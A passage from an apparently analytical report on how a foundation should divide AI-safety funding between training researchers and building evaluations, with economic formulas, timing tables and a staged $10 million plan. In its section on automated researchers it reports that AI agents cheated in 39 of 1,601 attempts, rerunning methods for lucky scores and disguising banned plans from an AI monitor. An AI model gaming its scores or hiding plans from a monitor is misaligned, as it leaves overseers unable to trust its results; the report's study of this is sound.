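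Changes inside one country are more informative, because most of its law and politics stay the same. CAISI's regular budget was flat for three years, and its public assessments stopped in the third. Lack of money can't by itself explain why they stopped, so a larger appropriation may not restart them. In the EU, duties under the same law applied on time where experts had written a temporary code, but were delayed where companies were waiting for formal standards. The two sets of rules cover different products, so the comparison is imperfect, but it favours provisional guidance when a law can't be delayed.

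Britain will be another useful comparison as it spends the extra £120 million. If the institute hires experienced testers quickly and examines more models, money was holding it back. If its vacancies stay open while its computing bill rises, a foundation would have good reason to spend its next grant on supervisors.

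## Calculating the split and the order of spending

Unfilled vacancies can show a foundation which way to shift its funding, but not how much to shift. Economists usually recommend moving money from one use to the other until the last dollar adds the same amount in both. If another $100,000 would add more when spent on research managers than on the network test, it should go to the managers. Each further grant for managers will probably add less as their teams fill up, and at some point the test becomes the better use of the money.

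Because the rule is about the next dollar, past success is a poor guide to where to spend it. Training may have done far more good than testing over the past decade, but the next grant could still do more good if it went to testing.

### How easily one replaces the other

A formula that economists often use for two inputs shows what the rule implies for a whole budget:

*V* = (*aT*^ρ + (1 − *a*)*E*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

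*V* is the value of the safety work the field produces, *T* is the field's stock of trained people, and *E* is its stock of evaluation frameworks. The weight *a*, between 0 and 1, reflects how much people matter compared with frameworks. ρ (rho) measures how easily one can replace the other. Its highest value is 1, at which they are perfect substitutes. The further ρ falls below zero, the less an increase in either one can achieve without an increase in the other.

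One more unit of people costs *c_T* and adds *aT*^(ρ−1) × *V*^(1−ρ). One more unit of frameworks costs *c_E* and adds (1 − *a*)*E*^(ρ−1) × *V*^(1−ρ). The last dollar adds the same on both sides when each gain, divided by its cost, is equal. The *V* term cancels, which leaves

*aT*^(ρ−1) / *c_T* = (1 − *a*)*E*^(ρ−1) / *c_E*

and rearranging gives the best ratio of people to frameworks:

*T*/*E* = [(*a*/(1 − *a*)) × (*c_E*/*c_T*)]^(1/(1−ρ))

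Suppose people and frameworks matter equally, so *a* is 0.5, and a unit of frameworks costs twice as much as a unit of people. The square bracket then equals 2, and the split depends only on ρ:

| How easily each replaces the other | ρ | Units of people per unit of frameworks | Share of the budget for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easily | 0.8 | 32 | 94% |
| Fairly easily | 0.5 | 4 | 67% |
| Moderately | 0 | 2 | 50% |
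| With difficulty | −1 | 1.4 | 41% |
| Hardly at all | −4 | 1.1 | 36% |

If trained researchers and evaluation frameworks can easily substitute for each other, a funder mostly pays for whichever is cheaper. If they can't, the funder needs enough of both, so it spends more than half its money on the more expensive one.

Nobody has measured ρ for AI safety, so a funder has to guess. A funder that uses the split for ρ = 0.5 when ρ is really −1 gets 22% less than it could have, while the opposite mistake loses only 6%. The safer guess is therefore that people and frameworks are poor substitutes, an assumption that also fits most of what evaluators report about their work.

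*T* should count only people who can do useful work. If one new fellow in four finds a supervised post, each useful person costs as much as four fellowships. In the example, people would then cost twice as much as frameworks. The share of the budget spent on people falls from 67% to 33% with ρ at 0.5, but rises from 41% to 59% with ρ at −1, because the field still needs them and they now cost more. The extra money should go to supervision, since a shortage of supervisors raised the cost of each useful person.

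The formula also describes the whole field, and most funders are a small part of it. Suppose the field already has 30 units of people and 10 of frameworks, with ρ at −1 and the original costs. The next dollar adds 4.5 times as much when spent on frameworks as on people, and frameworks remain the better buy until the field has about 21 units of them. A foundation too small to close that gap should spend everything on frameworks, even though the best split for the whole field puts 41% of spending into people.

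### Adding time

The formula assumes that researchers and frameworks are both available immediately. Suppose instead that a training grant produces nothing for 18 months, then one unit of useful work a month. An evaluation grant of the same size pays for a test that produces 1.5 units a month from month 6 until it stops being useful 12 months later. By month 18 the test has produced 18 units and the trainees none. The trainees match that total at month 36, so training produces more only if the work still matters after then.

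The general version is short:

break-even month = training lag + (evaluation's monthly output × useful life) / training's monthly output

| Change to the example | Training overtakes after |
|---|---|
| None | 36 months |
| The training lag is 12 months | 30 months |
| The training lag is 24 months | 42 months |
| The test lasts 6 months | 27 months |
| The test lasts 24 months | 54 months |
| Half the trainees would have entered the field anyway | 54 months |

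The example slightly overstates the value of the test because it ignores upkeep, and also overstates the value of training because it assumes that no researchers leave.

Some deadlines are fixed, such as the date Illinois starts requiring audits. A grant made in January 2027 would have 12 months to produce results before then. In that time, the evaluation work would produce nine units and the training would produce none.

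Most deadlines in AI safety are guesses. This uncertainty favors training because, if the deadline comes late, the trainees will still be working long after the test has expired. Suppose there is a constant chance *h* each month that the work stops mattering. If each month's output is weighted by the chance that it still matters, the two grants are equal when e^(−12*h*) = 0.6, which makes *h* about 4.3%. Training is then the better choice if the average time left is more than about 23.5 months, a threshold much lower than 36 months.

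### A faster pace of AI progress

Deadlines that depend on AI's abilities may now be closer than funders assumed. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and published an account of it in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In passages that thezvi quotes, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

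The main public evidence is that benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices of method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. According to Rodriguez, Toby Ord also gets about 1.4 by treating part of the rise as a one-off jump from the much larger training run behind Anthropic's Mythos model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own cautions that the scores cover work that is easy to check and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

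A more serious objection is that Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence for the higher figure. Anthropic does seem to agree with METR. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said, in a filing for its stock market listing, that it has reached the point it defined as two years of progress in one year. But METR and Anthropic rely on much the same private data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. McCandlish has promised Anthropic's own analysis, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

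For now, a funder can run the timing example across the whole range. Suppose today's safety work stops mattering once AI reaches a certain level of ability, which was 60 months away at the old pace. Faster progress brings that date closer, but it may also make tests obsolete sooner.

| Pace compared with before | Months left | Units from training | Units from a test that still lasts 12 months | Units from a test whose life shortens in step |
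|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 42 | 18 | 18 |
| 1.3 | 46 | 28 | 18 | 14 |
| 1.4 | 43 | 25 | 18 | 13 |
| 2 | 30 | 12 | 18 | 9 |
| 3 | 20 | 2 | 18 | 6 |

The choice depends as much on how quickly tests wear out as on how quickly AI improves. If the test still lasts a year, it becomes the better choice once progress is about 1.7 times as fast as before. If its life shortens in proportion to the speedup, training remains the better choice until progress is about 2.3 times as fast. Both thresholds fall within METR's range, so even a funder who fully trusts METR can't settle the matter with this estimate.

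Some people think there is much less time than that. Rodriguez reports that Buck Shlegeris now sees about a one in three chance that AI companies build superintelligence within a year. Suppose the work stops mattering at month 12 in that case and at month 60 otherwise. Training still averages more than the evaluation, 28 units to 15. If the later date is month 36 instead, the evaluation still averages 15 but training drops to 12. A funder with short timelines should therefore estimate how much time would be left if the worst forecast is wrong.

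METR's evidence can also support the case for training researchers. Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. But if individuals are working several times faster while the company moves only twice as fast, something other than their output must be limiting its progress. One possibility is the time it takes to decide which results to believe, which is work for experienced people.

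### What automated researchers can do

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how much safety research AI agents can already do. They chose ten known faults in language models, including deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to fix a small open model.

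Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a way to retrain the model and wrote it up as a short paper. A monitor, also an AI model, then checked the code and rejected methods that copied a stronger model's behaviour or used benchmark questions. The agent trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks for that fault. The agents could see each other's results and try again. Chen and colleagues hid one more benchmark from the agents to test whether the fixes worked more widely.

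For all ten faults, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, without much harm to the models' general abilities.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The agents tried about 150 methods for each fault and learned from the results, whereas the humans got one attempt. The best of 150 noisy scores will also look better than it really is. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results, which is more surprising and harder to attribute to the uneven comparison.

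In a separate trial, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the retrained model scored 65% on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The trial shows that a weaker model can help train a stronger one, but only against faults that someone has already named and can measure.

Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and excluded those attempts. Most of these agents reran an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score. Others tried to disguise a banned plan from the monitor. The monitors may have missed other cases.

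Much alignment research is hard to supervise because nobody has a reliable way to tell whether an answer is right. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated research on such questions could look convincing while containing unintentional, systematic errors that people and AI agents both miss. Developers would then be confident that a dangerous model was safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues do not test this argument with an experiment, and Chen and colleagues accept that their own results may not extend to such questions.

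The two papers together suggest that AI can replace some trained people and makes others more valuable. An agent costs about $4 an hour in computing for the model that runs it, while Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. At that rate, a full run by five agents costs at most $960, excluding the chips that train the target model. A researcher who spends one eight-hour day checking the results costs $1,200, which is more than running the agents. Reading all 1,601 short papers at an hour each would take most of a working year and cost about $240,000.

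Good tests also become more valuable, because the agents need a target to work toward. Chen and colleagues found that improving a model on a single benchmark did not produce a fix that worked elsewhere, so each fault needs several benchmarks. Faults that appear only after days of work will need slower and more expensive tests.

A funder who expects this kind of research to spread should therefore train fewer people to run standard experiments and more people to design tests and spot mistakes in automated work. But stopping training for beginners would be rash. Chen took part in the study through Anthropic's fellowship programme for newer researchers, and the study produced some of the best evidence that AI can do such researchers' work.

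### What earlier models can add

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research and field-building nonprofit, published cost-effectiveness models of programmes for students and established researchers. The models measured benefit in quality-adjusted research years, which are years of research weighted for factors such as the researcher's ability and the relevance of the work. This unit is sensible for comparing two training programmes, but it doesn't work well for comparing training with testing because it counts only the research that a test attracts or speeds up. A test that stops a dangerous release might add no research years. The models' assumptions also need updating, since the field was much smaller in 2023 and AI agents could do far less of a researcher's work.

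*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation that includes the people who use test results. Six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, the media, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers interact over 40 monthly rounds. Depending on the run, either language models or fixed rules make the strategic decisions for the developers, the regulator and the funders. The funders respond to benchmark scores, sales, publicity and safety incidents, so a misleading benchmark can influence funding as well as research.

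The main experiment varied whether the benchmarks were public or secret. When all 13 were secret, the gap between a developer's scores and its customers' satisfaction shrank on ten and widened on three. It widened where the secret version happened to reward abilities that developers had already built. On a clinical benchmark, for instance, the secret version gave more credit for reasoning and less for medical knowledge, so scores rose even though the models were no more useful to the customers who needed that knowledge. A funder who pays for secret questions should therefore check that they test the same skills as the public ones.

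Dave and colleagues did not test a change in the funders' grants, and their simulation has no supply of trained researchers, so funders can't use it to decide how to split money between people and frameworks. They present it as a source of hypotheses, which seems right. In one small comparison, even the direction of the effect on market concentration depended on whether language models or fixed rules made the decisions. The code is public, so a philanthropist could pay someone to add a choice between funding people and funding frameworks.

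*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models the timing of safety work inside an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research that makes models more capable. Gan finds that when the computing power for safety work is taken from customers, the work should come early, because knowledge gained early reduces more of the future danger. In one scenario, early safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, while customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service.

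Those probabilities are assumptions about a scenario. Also, computing can be used on a safety problem immediately, whereas a trainee has to finish training first. Gan's dangerous period lasts 18 months, the same as the training lag in the timing example, so someone who started training when the period began would be ready only as it ended. If Gan is right about the danger, the case for early spending is even stronger for training than for computing, but only while the dangerous period is still some way off.

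### People first, frameworks first, or both in stages

If the funder in the timing example pays for the training and the test on the same day, the test expires in month 18, just as the trainees become useful, so they never get to work with it. The funder can avoid this by starting the training first and ordering the test a year later.

Suppose a foundation can make two grants of the size in the example, and that a current test and newly trained people produce one extra unit for each month they overlap. It could follow one of three rules:

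- People first: both grants pay for training on day one.
- Frameworks first: one grant pays for a test on day one, and the other pays for its successor from month 12, so that the new test is ready when the old one expires.
- Both in stages: training starts on day one, and work on a test starts in month 12.

| Work stops mattering after | People first | Frameworks first | Both in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
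| 24 months | 12 | 27 | 21 |
| 36 months | 36 | 36 | 48 |
| 48 months | 60 | 36 | 60 |
| 60 months | 84 | 36 | 72 |

Building frameworks first produces the most if the work stops mattering before month 27, and training researchers first produces the most if it matters beyond month 48. In between, funding in stages produces the most. If 24 and 60 months are equally likely, training researchers first averages 48 units and stages average 46.5, but stages produce nearly twice as much as training researchers first in the 24-month case. Giving up 1.5 units on average for that protection seems worthwhile for a funder who doesn't know the deadline.

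The advantage of stages comes entirely from the overlap. If the overlap adds only half a unit a month, stages do better between months 30 and 42, and if it adds nothing, they never do better. A foundation can make the overlap more valuable by choosing trainees who will work on the test, instead of running the two programmes separately.

Each rule also depends on conditions that the table leaves out. The "People first" rule requires supervisors with free time and access to tests that someone else has paid for. Without them, the foundation may only increase the number of people looking for jobs. The "Frameworks first" rule requires experienced builders who are available now. If they would otherwise be supervising juniors, building the first test will leave the field with fewer staff later. Building a test early also doesn't justify making it a binding standard early.

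Funding in stages requires a funder that keeps its word. A small evaluation group may refuse to hire permanent staff if its second grant depends on a vague review a year later. The foundation should write down in advance the conditions for releasing the second grant, and cover enough notice pay for the group to risk making permanent hires.

### A staged plan for $10 million

Suppose the foundation has $10 million to spend over three years and doesn't know how long its work will matter. It could commit $7 million, divided equally between people and frameworks, and hold back the rest. An equal division is a reasonable start because, with ρ at −1, the formula allocated between 41% and 59% of the budget to people, depending on how much a useful person costs. All the amounts are illustrative.

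| Period | People | Frameworks | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | $2.5 million | $1.5 million | – |
| Second year | $1 million | $2 million | – |
| Third year | – | – | $3 million |

In the first year, $1.2 million would go to hiring four research managers for two years, at $150,000 a year each, to join teams whose senior researchers are good but overstretched. The other $1.3 million would pay for 13 year-long placements in those teams at $100,000 each, so each manager would look after about three juniors. At least two of the juniors should work on the network test.

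A team of experienced people would start that test immediately, because it is useful even if time is short. Building it would take 24 person-months and cost $480,000, at $20,000 per person-month. Paying the second team to repeat the test would cost another $420,000, and computing and human test-takers would cost $600,000. The foundation could publish the method as provisional guidance, with a review after a year.

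In the second year, $2 million would pay for upkeep, the review and a replacement test. The replacement is due around month 18, when the first juniors should need less help. The $1 million for people would bring in experienced engineers and scientists from other fields, and continue funding for managers whose teams have done well. By then the foundation should also know whether its juniors are finding jobs.

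Several signs should change the plan:

- If fewer than half the juniors can work without close supervision by month 18, the foundation should stop paying for new placements and spend the money on supervisors.
- If evaluators have unspent money and posts that stay open for more than six months, the $3 million should go mostly to people. If their staff are instead waiting for computing, tools or usable tests, it should go mostly to frameworks.
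- If the two teams get very different scores on the network test, the foundation should withdraw the guidance and pay to find out why before it funds a replacement.
- If new models make the test useless within six months, the next grant should pay for a permanent team and reusable software, because another fixed set of tasks would probably expire just as fast.
- If AI agents start to produce evaluations that experts find useful, the foundation should spend less on writing tasks and more on people who can check them.
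- If Anthropic's promised analysis or a later METR study puts the pace well above twice the old rate, the foundation should favour work that can finish within a year. It should release the $3 million early instead of keeping it for a third year that may come too late.
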